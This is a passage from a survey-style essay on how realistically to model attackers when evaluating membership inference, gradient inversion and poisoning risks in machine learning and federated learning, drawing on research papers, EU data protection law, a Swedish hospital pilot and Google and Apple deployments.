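Audits focus on a single record because differential privacy protects each record separately. Most membership experiments instead report the share of all members that an attack finds, which can hide a complete loss of privacy for one person. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) illustrates this with an extreme mechanism called "name and shame", which publishes whether one particular person is in the dataset and reveals nothing about anyone else. In a test on 50,000 records, the mechanism passes because the attacker's overall success rate barely changes.

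Real models show a less extreme version of this. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 models, each trained on a random half of the CIFAR-10 photographs, to measure how exposed each record was. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attack detected 4% of members overall but detected the most exposed record 99.9% of the time. The most exposed photographs tended to be mislabelled, ambiguous or unusual, such as a boat on land. In a hospital's data, the most exposed records might be the scans of a patient with a rare condition.

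Since few evaluators can train 20,000 models, Aerni and colleagues suggest training 64 and inserting 500 canaries that resemble the most exposed records. They tested five defences this way, none of which offers a formal guarantee, and adapted the attack where a defence interfered with it. One defence, HAMP, scrambles the model's confidence scores but leaves its predicted labels intact. A standard attack that relies on those scores found 2.1% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. An adapted attack, which checked whether the model correctly labelled shifted and mirrored copies of a photograph, found almost three times as many.

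Another defence trains the released model only on synthetic images. It looked like the most private of the five when results were averaged over all records, but the attack detected 72.2% of its mislabelled canaries. Across the defences, the success rate on canaries was between 2 and more than 50 times the rate on random records.

DP-SGD did better than all five other defences. Aerni and colleagues added so little noise that ε exceeded 100 million, which gives no meaningful guarantee, but attacks on defences with similar accuracy still had a TPR at least 5.5 times as high. This complicates the case for assuming the strongest attacker, because DP-SGD protected people reasonably well without that guarantee when the dataset was natural and the attacker could not choose the training data or alter the updates. The experiments support using the best available attack and checking the most exposed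 records, and an evaluator can do both without giving the attacker unlimited powers.

### What a worst-case bound is for

The main objection to this approach is that a bound for an attacker who inserts records and reads every gradient does not estimate what a real outsider achieves, such as someone who can only query a hospital's diagnostic model. Supporters reply that it is not meant to. The guaranteed ε limits what any attacker can achieve, and an audit shows how much of that limit at least one attacker can reach under the conditions of the test. *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) describes the auditor as typically the model's owner or someone allowed to insert data, who plays the part of the attacker.

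Such an audit can check the software. Programmers often make mistakes in the DP-SGD code that shrinks the gradients or adds the noise, and Nasr and colleagues (2023) found errors that earlier audits had missed. Finding such errors requires a strong attacker. If a program is supposed to provide an ε of 4 but provides 6, an attack that measures 5 will reveal the error, but one that measures 0.31 will not. Dorseuil and colleagues add that a regulator could use the same method to check whether a company provides the level of privacy it promised.

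*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) treats estimating the risk from a realistic attacker as a separate use of auditing. The evaluator decides what the attacker can see and do, runs the best attack within those limits and reports the result for that attacker only. The objection that strong assumptions overstate the risk is therefore fair when someone presents a worst-case bound as a forecast. It is weaker when the attacker is a consortium member, who can insert records and receives the shared model in every round.

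## The case for testing under realistic limits

Other researchers want an evaluation to predict how much an attacker with ordinary means could learn from a model that an organisation would actually deploy, and they regard exaggerating this as a harmful mistake. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) make this case most fully in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*. Du and colleagues argue similarly about gradient inversion.

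### What an exaggerated risk costs

Differential privacy is the standard protection against membership inference, but the noise it adds usually makes a model less accurate. Jebreel and colleagues argue that developers cannot make ε small enough to give meaningful privacy without a significant loss of accuracy. They also argue that in medicine even a 1% drop can have serious consequences, particularly for patients with rare diseases. A drop of one percentage point means 100 more mistakes for every 10,000 patients screened. Jebreel and colleagues prefer ordinary methods against overfitting, such as stopping the training early, which offer no formal guarantee but can improve accuracy.

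DP-SGD loses accuracy mainly because of the requirement for a strong privacy guarantee, since it did well with very little noise in tests by Aerni and colleagues.

Exaggerating the risk can also stop a project. A hospital that sees few cases of a rare disease cannot train a good model alone. If its lawyers read the success rate in an attack paper as the risk to its own patients, it may stay out of a consortium that would have helped those patients. Jebreel and colleagues extend the argument to regulation, suggesting that unless someone finds better attacks, the risks of predictive models are mild enough to consider relaxing the rules.

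### Five conditions for a genuine threat

Jebreel and colleagues start from statistical disclosure control, the field that studies which data a statistics office can safely publish. It separates identity disclosure, where someone links an anonymous record to a person, from attribute disclosure, where someone learns a confidential fact such as a diagnosis. Membership inference can lead to attribute disclosure indirectly. In their framework, it is a genuine privacy threat only if all of the following conditions hold:

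| Condition | What it requires | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| C0: sensitive disclosure | The training data cover a whole population, no two records match on everything the attacker knows but differ in the confidential value, and the attacker's assumed knowledge is plausible | None |
| C1: no overfitting | The model does about as well on new data as on its training data | Accuracy gap of at most 10 percentage points |
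| C2: competitive model | Someone might actually deploy the model | Accuracy at most 5% below the best published result |
| C3: reliable inference | Nearly everyone the attack flags is a member | Some members found at an FPR near zero, and a PPV of at least 95% when 10% of candidates are members |
| C4: affordable attack | A likely attacker has the necessary resources | At most one additional model, a fairly simple decision rule and a moderate number of queries |

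C3 uses the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged records that really are members. If p is the share of members among the candidates,

PPV = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR).

On one image classifier, the attack by Shokri and colleagues flagged 99% of members (TPR) and about 3% of non-members (FPR). With equal numbers of members and non-members, 97% of the candidates it flagged were members (PPV). If only 100 of 1,000 candidates are members, the attack flags 99 members and about 28 non-members, and the PPV falls to 78%. Jebreel and colleagues consider even this 10% share of members generous to the attacker, since training sets are often small samples of a large population.

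For C4, they cite Recital 26 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), under which assessors should consider the means an attacker is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and available technology. They regard an attack as disproportionate if it takes as much computation as training the target model did.

### How 61 published results fared

Jebreel and colleagues applied these conditions to 13 influential black-box attacks on neural-network classifiers. Most of the attacks had several test datasets, for a total of 61 attack-dataset pairs.

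| Condition | Assessed | Met |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | 37 pairs | 10 |
| C2 | 50 pairs | 12 |
| C1 and C2 | 37 pairs | 7 |
| C3 | 61 pairs, some with missing figures | 16 |
| C4 | 13 attacks | 5 |
| C1 to C4 together | 61 pairs | 0 |

The count for C2 should be nine instead of 12, because three of the models are within five percentage points of the best published result but more than 5% below it. The count of seven for C1 and C2 together doesn't change.

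Many of the failures were by a wide margin. One image classifier was right on 97.9% of its training images but only 20.4% of new ones. Eight of the ten models that met C1 worked on easy data: handwritten digits, census records or measurements of cancer cells. Among the seven pairs that met both C1 and C2, only one attack was reliable. It identified a single member of a set of handwritten digits and needed 50 additional models to do so.

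Jebreel and colleagues argue that target models in experiments overfit because their training sets are too small. Researchers often reserve part of a dataset, sometimes half, for the shadow models, whereas a company would train the target on all the data it had.

This is a fair criticism of the literature, but C1 and C2 describe the target model, not the attack. An experiment that fails either condition provides little evidence about realistic models, but that does not mean the attack would fail against one. Settling that question takes new experiments. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026), from the same group, found that a leading attack lost much of its advantage against well-trained models.

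The review also leaves out the attackers most specific to collaborative learning. Jebreel and colleagues exclude white-box attacks partly because real attackers usually cannot obtain a model's parameters, but clients in ordinary federated learning already have them. They also cite a theoretical result that an attacker who knows the model's error on a record learns nothing more from the parameters, and this is the only one of their reasons that also applies to federated learning.

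### How high the accuracy bar is

Jebreel and colleagues call their thresholds deliberately permissive and say that stricter ones would only strengthen their conclusions. That reply does not address the possibility that C2 is already too strict. C2 compares each target's accuracy with the best published result, and some of those results depended on large amounts of additional data.

The record for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, comes from *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), whose model first trained on JFT-300M, Google's internal collection of about 300 million images. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (Foret, Kleiner and colleagues, 2020) set the record for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, with a model that had also trained on JFT images. The figure for ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, comes from *SATA*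 (Nikzad, Gao and colleagues, 2024).

| Dataset | Best published accuracy | Minimum for C2 | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 94.5% | 96.5% for a standard network without extra data |
| CIFAR-100 | 96.1% | 91.3% | 89.7% for the best model of Foret and colleagues without extra data |
| ImageNet | 94.9% | 90.2% | 76.1% for ResNet-50 and 83.8% for ConvNeXt-B, two widely used models |

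The minimum for CIFAR-10 is reasonable because a standard network can reach it. On CIFAR-100, however, the model that Foret and colleagues presented as the best without additional data would fail C2. On ImageNet, a model with nearly two billion parameters in *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021) set a record accuracy of 90.45% and would barely pass. A hospital judges a model against what its own data and budget allow, so it may well deploy one that is uncompetitive under C2.

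Most of the experiments would still fail C2 if it required less accuracy. Several of the targets trained on CIFAR-100 were right on only about 20% of new images, too few for anyone to deploy them. The change would matter for LiRA and RMIA, two of the strongest attacks, which compare the target's confidence in a record with that of models the attacker has trained. On CIFAR-10, both met C1 and C3, and each found about 2% of the members with almost no false alarms. Their targets were 90.0% and 92.4% accurate, so both would have met C2 if it allowed a shortfall of 10% instead of 5%, and the verdict on them would then depend only on C4.

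### What an attacker can afford

C4 counts any attack that needs two or more additional models as computationally demanding, however small the models are. LiRA uses 32 to 256 of them. Training that many very large models would be impractical, but a classifier for a few thousand patient records may train in minutes on an ordinary computer. One version of LiRA also trains all its models in advance, without the records it will later test, so an attacker can reuse them for every target.

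C4 also conflicts with C3. A model may assign high confidence to a record because the record was in its training data or because it is easy, and additional models help the attacker tell these cases apart. Eleven of the 16 reliable results therefore came from attacks in the high-resource category, and the two attacks that needed the fewest resources produced none.

Running such attacks may also be starting to require less skill. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) includes a shadow-model attack among its tests for AI agents because an agent can run it from a command line without access to the model's internals. This doesn't reduce the computing cost, but Recital 26 also refers to available technology, which changes over time.

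*Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) uses the same legal standard to argue the other side. It argues that measuring the TPR at a low FPR fits the GDPR's "reasonably likely" test because this measure focuses on the people an attacker can identify with confidence. It also describes membership inference as a bound on the success of other attacks. On this view, a membership test can warn of more serious leaks even if learning that someone was in the data would do no harm. Jebreel and colleagues acknowledge that membership inference is a building block for reconstruction, but they prefer to measure reconstruction and attribute disclosure directly.

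### The membership paradox

The most original argument of Jebreel and colleagues concerns C0 and does not depend on how good the attack is. If the training data cover only part of a population, someone outside the data may share everything the attacker knows about the target, so the target can plausibly deny being a member. If the data cover the whole population, as a census does, everyone already knows that the target is in them. Membership inference is therefore either inconclusive or pointless, which they call the membership paradox.

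The argument works well when the attacker knows only a person's age, sex and postcode, but less well when the attacker has a detailed record. Suppose a clinic trains a model on the records of 2,000 of the 5,000 people with HIV in a region. An attacker has one person's full blood-test results, without the diagnosis, and correctly infers that the record was in the training data. The attacker has now learned the diagnosis, even though the data are not exhaustive and membership was not public. The person cannot claim that the record is someone else's, because probably nobody else has the same results. Jebreel and colleagues recognise that revealing membership in a sensitive dataset can itself violate privacy, but they still require the data to be exhaustive.

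Jebreel and colleagues also count only unequivocal disclosure as a threat, but people often act on probabilities. If an employer's estimate that an applicant attended an addiction programme rises from 10% to 78%, the employer may reject the application without giving a reason, so the applicant gets no chance to deny it. Elsewhere in the paper, they say that an effective attack should significantly shift the attacker's prior belief, which an attack can do with a PPV well below 95%.

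They answer that uncertain inferences may provide leads for further investigation but leave the target with plausible deniability. That deniability is useful where an accuser has to prove something, as in court, but it offers less protection from an insurer, a relative or a blackmailer.

The difference affects what organisations do. Jebreel and colleagues advise developers whose data do not meet C0 to avoid protections that would reduce accuracy. If the data do meet C0, they recommend changing the data, for example by training on a sample of the population or replacing unusual values with synthetic ones. The clinic in the example has already trained on a sample, so under this advice it would add no noise.

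### Requiring every condition at once

Requiring attacks to meet several demanding conditions at once produces failures even when each condition is met fairly often, though it would be right to require them all if each were truly necessary. If C1 to C4 were independent and attacks met them at the rates in the review, the expected number of pairs meeting all four would be about 0.4 out of 61, so a result of zero is unsurprising and adds little to the separate counts.

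C0 makes success impossible in principle because it requires exhaustive data, and by the paradox, membership inference reveals nothing new when the data are exhaustive. Jebreel and colleagues leave C0 out of their final tally, which covers only C1 to C4.

The conditions are more useful when assessed separately than when combined into a single test. A hospital can measure its own model's accuracy gap, estimate the share of members among plausible candidates and work out what resources an attack would require. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) supports this approach because it found that how well particular attacks work depends heavily on the threat model and the measure of success.

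### The same dispute over poisoning

Researchers had already had a similar debate about poisoning, in which compromised clients send harmful updates to damage the shared model. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) objected that leading attacks assumed control of up to 25% of clients. Google's phone keyboard has about a billion installations, so 25% would be 250 million devices, which would cost over $6 billion at their estimate of $25 per phone. A more plausible attacker, such as an insider at the company that makes the app, would probably also control the server and not need to attack through the clients.

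Shejwalkar and colleagues proposed much lower limits. An attacker who only corrupts the data on devices might reach 0.1% of clients, and one who breaks into the devices and rewrites their updates might reach 0.01%. They then measured the shared model's accuracy when the server simply averages the updates:

| Dataset | No attack | Corrupted data, 0.1% of clients | Rewritten updates, 0.01% of clients |
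|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

They concluded that federated learning is highly robust in practice. The last column does not fit that description well, since they call a fall from 85% to between 78% and 82% significant for a commercial service. The conclusion is more convincing for servers with a simple defence, such as a cap on the size of each update. In most settings, attacks on these servers lower accuracy by less than one percentage point, even with 1% of clients compromised.

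Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made the same complaint in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*. Many attacks assume that malicious clients take part in every round, although the server normally picks clients at random. If it picks 10 of 100 clients, an attacker must compromise about 71 to have a 99% chance of getting at least four into a given round. The chance that the server picks any particular client five times in a row is 0.001%.

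Chen and colleagues tested six backdoor attacks, which teach a model to misbehave on inputs chosen by the attacker. They used 100 clients with uneven data, slow devices and unreliable connections, and made 1% to 10% of them malicious. They averaged success over the last tenth of the training rounds, since a high score in the final round may be a fluke. Several attacks succeeded almost completely on many datasets under idealised conditions, but results varied widely under practical ones. On hospital records from Texas, one attack remained effective while three others did poorly. On shopping records, one attack succeeded at a particular share of malicious clients but ruined the model's ordinary accuracy, which an operator would notice. Several attacks still worked well on photographs, film reviews and news articles.

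Testing under realistic limits therefore changed which attacks looked dangerous, but some attacks remained dangerous. Researchers have also disagreed about which limits are realistic. The range that Chen and colleagues call practical runs from ten times Shejwalkar and colleagues' higher limit to a thousand times their lower one.

The comparison between poisoning and privacy attacks also has limits. A poisoner needs enough influence to outweigh the honest clients, so the number of compromised devices largely determines the risk. A privacy attacker may need only the server's position and can do serious harm by exposing one person. Chen and colleagues left privacy attacks for future work, but expect that the same gap between research and practice may exist there.

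## The case for fitting the assumptions to each deployment

The two positions described so far fix the attacker in advance. One gives the attacker every power that a privacy proof allows. The other sets the same limits for every system, such as Jebreel and colleagues' rule that a likely attacker has the resources for only one additional model. A third position is that no single attacker is realistic for every system. An evaluator should therefore first establish who takes part in the system, what each party receives, what the data are worth and what outside data exist, and then use the answers to define the attacker.

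The answers matter for membership inference with shadow models because the attacker needs records that resemble the training data. A stranger who can only query a hospital's model would have to obtain such records first, whereas another hospital in the same consortium has thousands in its archive. That hospital also has the model's parameters and helped choose the training settings. But it has a reputation to protect, its staff have a duty of confidentiality, and the other members know its identity. The owner of one phone among millions doesn't have these advantages or restraints.

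The value of the data affects how much effort an attacker will put in. Few people would spend a week trying to recover a stranger's typing habits, but a blackmailer might spend months on a politician's psychiatric record. However, the data's value to an attacker can differ from the harm it could do to the person it describes. A jealous relative might never pay for a record but could do a great deal of damage with it.

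### Means reasonably likely to be used

European data protection law already requires a judgement of this kind. The GDPR covers only information about people who are identified or identifiable. To decide whether someone is identifiable, assessors must consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the organisation that controls the data or by anyone else, according to Recital 26 in the regulation's preamble. The relevant factors include cost, time and available technology, which Jebreel and colleagues cite, as well as technological developments. If no such means would identify anyone, the information is anonymous and the GDPR does not apply.

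The EU Court of Justice interpreted a nearly identical phrase from an earlier law in *Breyer*, a 2016 case about the internet addresses of people who had visited German government websites. The Court held that information can be personal data even if no single party has everything needed to identify the person. The test is whether someone is reasonably likely to combine the pieces, which is not the case if the law prohibits doing so or if it would take "a disproportionate effort in terms of time, cost and man-power" (quoted by the law firm Keller and Heckman, 2025).

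A legal prohibition may have gaps, though. Utredningen om integritetsfrämjande teknik i förvaltningen, a Swedish government inquiry into privacy-enhancing technology, discusses the case in *En stärkt förmåga till modern datadelning* (2026). German law did not allow a direct transfer of the additional information needed to identify a visitor, but it did allow a route through the authorities, for instance after a cyberattack. The Court therefore treated the addresses as personal data. Likewise, a consortium agreement that forbids members to attack one another's data is relevant evidence, but it does not settle whether an attack is reasonably likely.

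### When an AI model counts as anonymous

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body responsible for consistent application of the GDPR, applied this test to machine learning in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The Irish authority had asked whether a model trained on personal data is always anonymous, and the EDPB answered that it is not and that authorities must decide case by case. A model is anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, the likelihood of someone extracting personal data directly from the model and the likelihood of someone obtaining them through queries, deliberately or by accident, are both insignificant.

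This standard is stricter than Jebreel and colleagues' conditions. It covers probabilistic extraction, including statistical inferences that may be wrong, whereas they count only near-certain disclosure as a threat. It also applies to each person separately, so a low average risk is not enough. A single patient as exposed as the most exposed records in Aerni and colleagues' experiments could invalidate a hospital's claim that its model is anonymous.

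The EDPB lists factors that resemble the parts of a threat model:

- the training data, the model and the training procedure, including how unusual the records are;
- the context of release, such as restrictions on access and legal safeguards;
- additional information that a given person may have;
- the cost and time needed to obtain such information;
- current technology and its likely development.

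The authorities may accept different levels of testing for different deployments. An unknown number of people can attack a public model with an unknown range of methods, while only employees can reach an internal one. But the organisation also has to consider unintended third parties and the risk of someone gaining direct access to the model. If the model passes a test, that is evidence that it resists only the attacks the test covered.

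The Opinion concerns AI models, but its reasoning is also relevant to the updates that clients send. Under FedAvg, the server in effect receives a new model trained on each participating client's records in every round.

### Identifiability from the recipient's side

A server may hold an update without knowing which patients it came from, while the hospital that sent it knows them all. The EU Court of Justice considered a comparable situation in *EDPS v SRB*, summarised in its press release on the *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025). The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. It replaced their identities with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Several commenters complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) that the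 SRB had not told them about the transfer.

The Court held that such coded data are not necessarily personal data in every case and for every person. If the coding effectively prevents a recipient from identifying anyone, the data may be anonymous for that recipient. But the SRB's duty to inform people arose when it collected the comments, so the Court assessed that duty from the SRB's point of view, regardless of whether Deloitte could identify who wrote them.

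The case concerned the data protection rules for EU institutions, which use the same concept of personal data as the GDPR. Applied to federated learning, the ruling suggests that an update could be personal data for one recipient and anonymous for another, depending on what each can do with it. A hospital could not justify telling its patients nothing on the grounds that the server can't identify them.

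The European Commission wants to write a similar approach into the GDPR. Under its Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025, information would not be personal data for an organisation that has no reasonably likely means of identifying the person, even if another organisation could identify them. The proposed changes were still pending in June 2026, when the Swedish inquiry recommended waiting for the outcome before considering national rules on re-identification. Until EU legislators adopt a new definition, evaluators have to work with the existing one and the case law.

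### The motivated intruder

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, offers a more concrete test. As the Swedish inquiry describes it, a "motivated intruder" with reasonable competence but no specialist knowledge of re-identification tries to identify people in supposedly anonymous data. The intruder may use the internet, libraries and information from public authorities, but may not break into computers or commit other crimes. If the attempt fails, the protection is considered sufficient. The test is based on Recital 26 but specifies the attacker's abilities, which the recital leaves open.

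| Test | Skill | Time and money | Outside data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recital 26 and *Breyer* | No fixed level | Anything short of disproportionate effort | Data held by others, if the attacker has a likely and lawful way to get them |
| Opinion 28/2024 | Depends on who can reach the model | Cost and time of obtaining additional information | Whatever the person concerned may have or obtain |
| *EDPS v SRB* | The recipient's own ability to identify people | No separate limit | Whatever the recipient is reasonably likely to obtain |
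| Motivated intruder | Reasonable competence, no specialist knowledge | No stated budget | Public sources |

None of the tests specifies a sum of money. The motivated intruder is also a poor model of an attacker in collaborative learning, because most of the attacks described earlier require specialist skills and many require non-public data, both of which a consortium member may have.

### Two Swedish hospitals

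A Swedish pilot shows how much these choices matter. Region Halland, a regional healthcare provider, and Sahlgrenska University Hospital wanted to train a model to predict whether heart failure patients would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. AI Sweden, the national centre for applied AI, supported the project. Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, advised the two providers in late 2022 and published its reasoning in *Federerad maskininlärning mellan två vårdgivare* (2023).

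The providers agreed on a model and a set of variables, such as sex, age and length of stay. Each would train the model on its own patients' data for a fixed number of passes and send the parameters to a central server, which would combine them and return the result for the next round. The providers tested this arrangement without real patient data.

IMY considered three legal questions. The first was whether the providers could train on their own patients' data. IMY concluded that they appeared to have a legal basis, because such work could count as improving the quality of care. The second was whether federated training would disclose one provider's patient data to the other, which the design was meant to avoid. The third was whether the law would allow such a disclosure.

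On the second question, IMY considered two attacks that needed only the trained shared model and the attacker's own training data, both of which each provider would have. The providers estimated that an attack would take specialist knowledge of federated learning, deliberate intent and a couple of weeks' work, and might then succeed.

In the membership attack, one provider feeds the model its own patients' records and some invented ones, and notes the predictions. It trains a second model to tell the two groups apart from these predictions, then uses it to find other records that were probably in the training data. After removing its own patients, it is left with likely patients of the other provider. The attack works only if the two providers' patients are fairly similar.

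IMY's example is learning whether people with certain characteristics, such as a 67-year-old woman with blood group AB, have heart failure. Several women in the region may fit that description, so the membership paradox of Jebreel and colleagues applies unless the attacker has more variables or outside data.

In the other attack, which IMY calls model inversion, the attacker starts with a random record and changes its values until the model predicts readmission with near certainty. IMY treats the result as a probable training record. This is less convincing, because a high prediction shows only that the model gives such a patient a high probability of readmission, and it could do the same for an invented patient with severe heart failure.

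IMY concluded that it would be "possible, albeit cumbersome" for either provider to obtain personal data from the other, so it considered that combining the local models could amount to disclosure. IMY reported no measured success rate for either attack and set no threshold for how likely an attack must be. Its assessment also predates Opinion 28/2024, which uses a standard of insignificant likelihood. The attacker IMY assumed might succeed, but a motivated intruder without specialist knowledge would probably have failed.

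The answer to the second question made the third decisive. Swedish law generally treats patient data as secret, even between public authorities, and IMY did not assess whether any exception applied. The providers therefore had no confirmed legal basis for a possible disclosure. IMY stressed that its conclusion did not extend to all forms of federated learning. It suggested several ways to reduce the risk, including simpler models, less training and differential privacy, but did not examine them.

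### What happened after the pilot

Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, report that IMY's finding kept the project from continuing, despite the project's potential to improve care. One of them works at AI Sweden, which supported the pilot. If their account is accurate, the mere possibility of an attack stopped a medical project, which is the harm that Jebreel and colleagues warn about.

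Valadi and colleagues describe the finding as one about gradient inversion, but this does not match IMY's report. IMY did fear that the local parameters might carry personal data to the server, but the two attacks it describes start from the shared model. Secure aggregation can prevent a server from inverting one hospital's update, but it would not prevent either of those attacks.

According to AI Sweden's *Five years of information-driven healthcare*, the pilot also led to a research project called LeakPro. Valadi and colleagues published their attack code there. They studied images and found reconstruction improbable for many modern models, but left open whether this applies to tabular records like those in the pilot. They concluded that the risk is best assessed case by case.

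Valadi and colleagues also report that Swedish policy has since become more favourable. In June 2025, the government ordered the inquiry mentioned above. The inquiry's instructions, *Integritetsbevarande metoder för en mer datadriven och samverkande förvaltning* (2025), describe privacy-preserving methods as a way to support data sharing and AI development. A year later, the inquiry recommended that public bodies use these methods more. It estimated that better data sharing could be worth 30 to 80 billion kronor a year, of which 10 to 40 billion would depend directly on the methods.

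For the two hospitals, the change is smaller than this suggests. The inquiry's recommendations are proposals, not law or a new position from IMY. The inquiry still cites IMY's finding that models can retain personal data, and it advises combining federated learning with other protections. Its first priorities are synthetic data, differential privacy and secure multi-party computation, which lets organisations analyse their data jointly without revealing them to one another. It also notes that using privacy-enhancing technology does not create a right to share data. The hospitals would still have to show either that the other side could not identify patients or that the law permitted the disclosure.

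### Who chooses the attacker

An organisation that wants to use a model usually writes the threat model too, so it can choose an attacker that its system will withstand. The Swedish hospitals could have described a curious nurse instead of a machine-learning specialist, though both may well work there. *EDPS v SRB* may make such choices more tempting. Stalla-Bourdillon, in *Between nuance and caution*, warns against reading the judgment in a way that disregards established methods of removing identities and controlling statistical disclosure. On such a reading, a hospital might argue that its partner has no reason to identify anyone and therefore add no noise to its updates.

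Supporters of tailored assumptions reply that the organisation should justify each assumption in writing. The EDPB expects the documentation to include the threat model, the risk assessment and reports on who tested the model, when, how and to what extent. If an authority cannot confirm from these documents that the protection is effective, it can find that the organisation has failed to meet its duty of accountability.

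Others can check written reasons, even if the author is not impartial. If a hospital states that nobody at its partner has the skills for an attack, a reviewer can ask whether the partner employs data scientists. If the hospital leaves out theft, as the motivated intruder test does, the reviewer can ask why, since criminals do steal health data.

### When the deployment changes

An assessment can also become outdated. A consortium may admit a new member, a company may publish a model it built for internal use, or someone may release a dataset that makes an old attack easier. The organisation should therefore set a date for reviewing its assumptions and list the events that require an earlier review. Opinion 28/2024 supports regular reassessment.

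A review helps only if the organisation can still act on the result. A hospital can withdraw access to a model that it runs on its own computers, and a server operator can delete stored updates. Assuming a strong attacker is therefore easier to justify for a public release, which nobody can recall, than for a service that the operator can switch off. The Swedish inquiry adds that there is less opportunity to defeat the protection if a recipient keeps protected data only briefly.

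### Comparing one system with another

Results are hard to compare when each evaluator assumes a different attacker. If an attack finds 2% of patients in one hospital's model and 5% in another's, the second model may leak more, or its evaluator may have assumed a better-informed attacker. A developer choosing between two defences needs to know which explanation is correct.

Reporting results for the strongest attacker alongside those for the tailored one helps with this problem. The tailored result describes one kind of attacker, while a worst-case result, such as the bound Nasr and colleagues measured for their strongest attacker, gives evaluators a common reference point. Evaluators would still have to use the same definition of the strongest attacker and comparable attack methods.

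Tailored assessments also take a lot of work. The IMY pilot involved about 15 people over several months and still left the main legal question open. A small clinic could not manage that much work for each new model. The Swedish inquiry found no general guidelines for testing resistance to re-identification, and warned that the resulting uncertainty can lead organisations to remove more information than necessary or not to share data at all. It proposed guidance on assessing the risk and shared services for public bodies, which could include test environments and penetration testing, in which experts try to break a system's protection. Such services could test similar hospitals against the same attackers, which would make their results easier to compare.

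## What the server sees and can do in deployed systems

Many attack papers assume that the server sees each client's update separately, and some also assume that it tampers with the model. Operators' papers show how often servers see individual updates, but they cannot establish how realistic tampering is, because that depends on whether clients would notice and whether anyone would take the risk.

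### Google's keyboard

Google has documented its phone keyboard, Gboard, in unusual detail. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes more than twenty language models, each for one language and country. At least 6,500 phones contributed to each round, out of estimated populations of 0.8 to 16.6 million. The server added noise for differential privacy as it combined the updates, and the guarantee covers everything one phone contributes.

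Secure aggregation protected only two of these models, the ones for English in the United States and Spanish in Spain. For the others, the server could read each phone's update. Xu and colleagues found that secure aggregation made training notably slower, and the protocol worked poorly with the large rounds that strong differential privacy requires.

According to Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Advances in private training for production on-device language models*, Gboard had more than 30 such models by February 2024, and secure aggregation still covered only those two. The values of ε ranged from 0.994 to 13.69, with δ at 10⁻¹⁰. One phone's data can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most 2.7 at the lower end of that range and about 880,000 at the upper end.

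The lowest value came from large populations. For Portuguese in Brazil, more than 12,000 phones joined each round, and each phone took part at most twice in 2,000 rounds. With a million phones and 6,500 per round, the server would have to start reusing phones after 153 rounds, and each extra contribution from a phone weakens the privacy guarantee.

The assumption that the server sees individual updates was true for most Gboard models in this period, because the server added noise only after receiving them. Xu and colleagues assumed an honest-but-curious server. Their software could process updates without storing them, so an intruder might have needed access during training to read them.

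### Google's move to protected hardware

Google has since redesigned the system. In the version that Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) describe in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, phones no longer compute updates. They encrypt the training data and upload it. The training runs inside trusted execution environments, areas of a server's processor that are designed to keep even the machine's owner from reading their memory. Such hardware can also prove which program it is running, which is called attestation. The process works as follows:

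1. Google publishes the training program, and the software that runs it, in a public log.
2. The phone checks the log, encrypts its data and attaches a policy that lists the programs allowed to use them.
3. A key service, which also runs in protected hardware, gives the decryption key only to a program on that list.
4. The program trains the model and adds noise before it releases any result.

The staff who run the training receive the results and can see which uploads the program uses in each round, but not what the uploads contain.

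For a Japanese model, the new system gathered 17.8 million uploads in about six days, whereas the old one had used 8.5 million phones over 38 days. In a live test of an English model, typing speed and corrections stayed about the same while the privacy budget fell from 0.641 to 0.215. These figures use a different measure of differential privacy, usually written ρ. The standard conversion

ε ≤ ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ))

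gives an ε of at most 8.3 for the old model and 4.7 for the new one, if δ is again 10⁻¹⁰.

The usual definition of federated learning requires data to stay on the device, but Google now defines it by the control clients keep over their data and over the programs that use it. The operator no longer has updates to invert, but anyone who breaks into the protected hardware gets the text people typed instead of a gradient computed from it. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current trusted execution environments have known weaknesses. They also mention a less radical design, Meta's Papaya, in which phones still compute the updates and protected hardware combines them.

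### Apple's analytics

*Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy* describes an analytics programme in which each device adds the noise before sending anything to Apple. To learn which prompts people often type into its emoji generator, Apple polls randomly chosen devices, whose owners have opted in, on whether a particular phrase has appeared on them. A device may send the true answer or a random one, so no single answer is reliable. Apple can detect a phrase only if hundreds of people have used it.

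The post gives neither ε nor the number of devices. The programme collects statistics and does not train a model on the devices. Daly and colleagues note that Apple has used federated learning for Siri's speech recognition and for its keyboard, but the post does not cover those systems.

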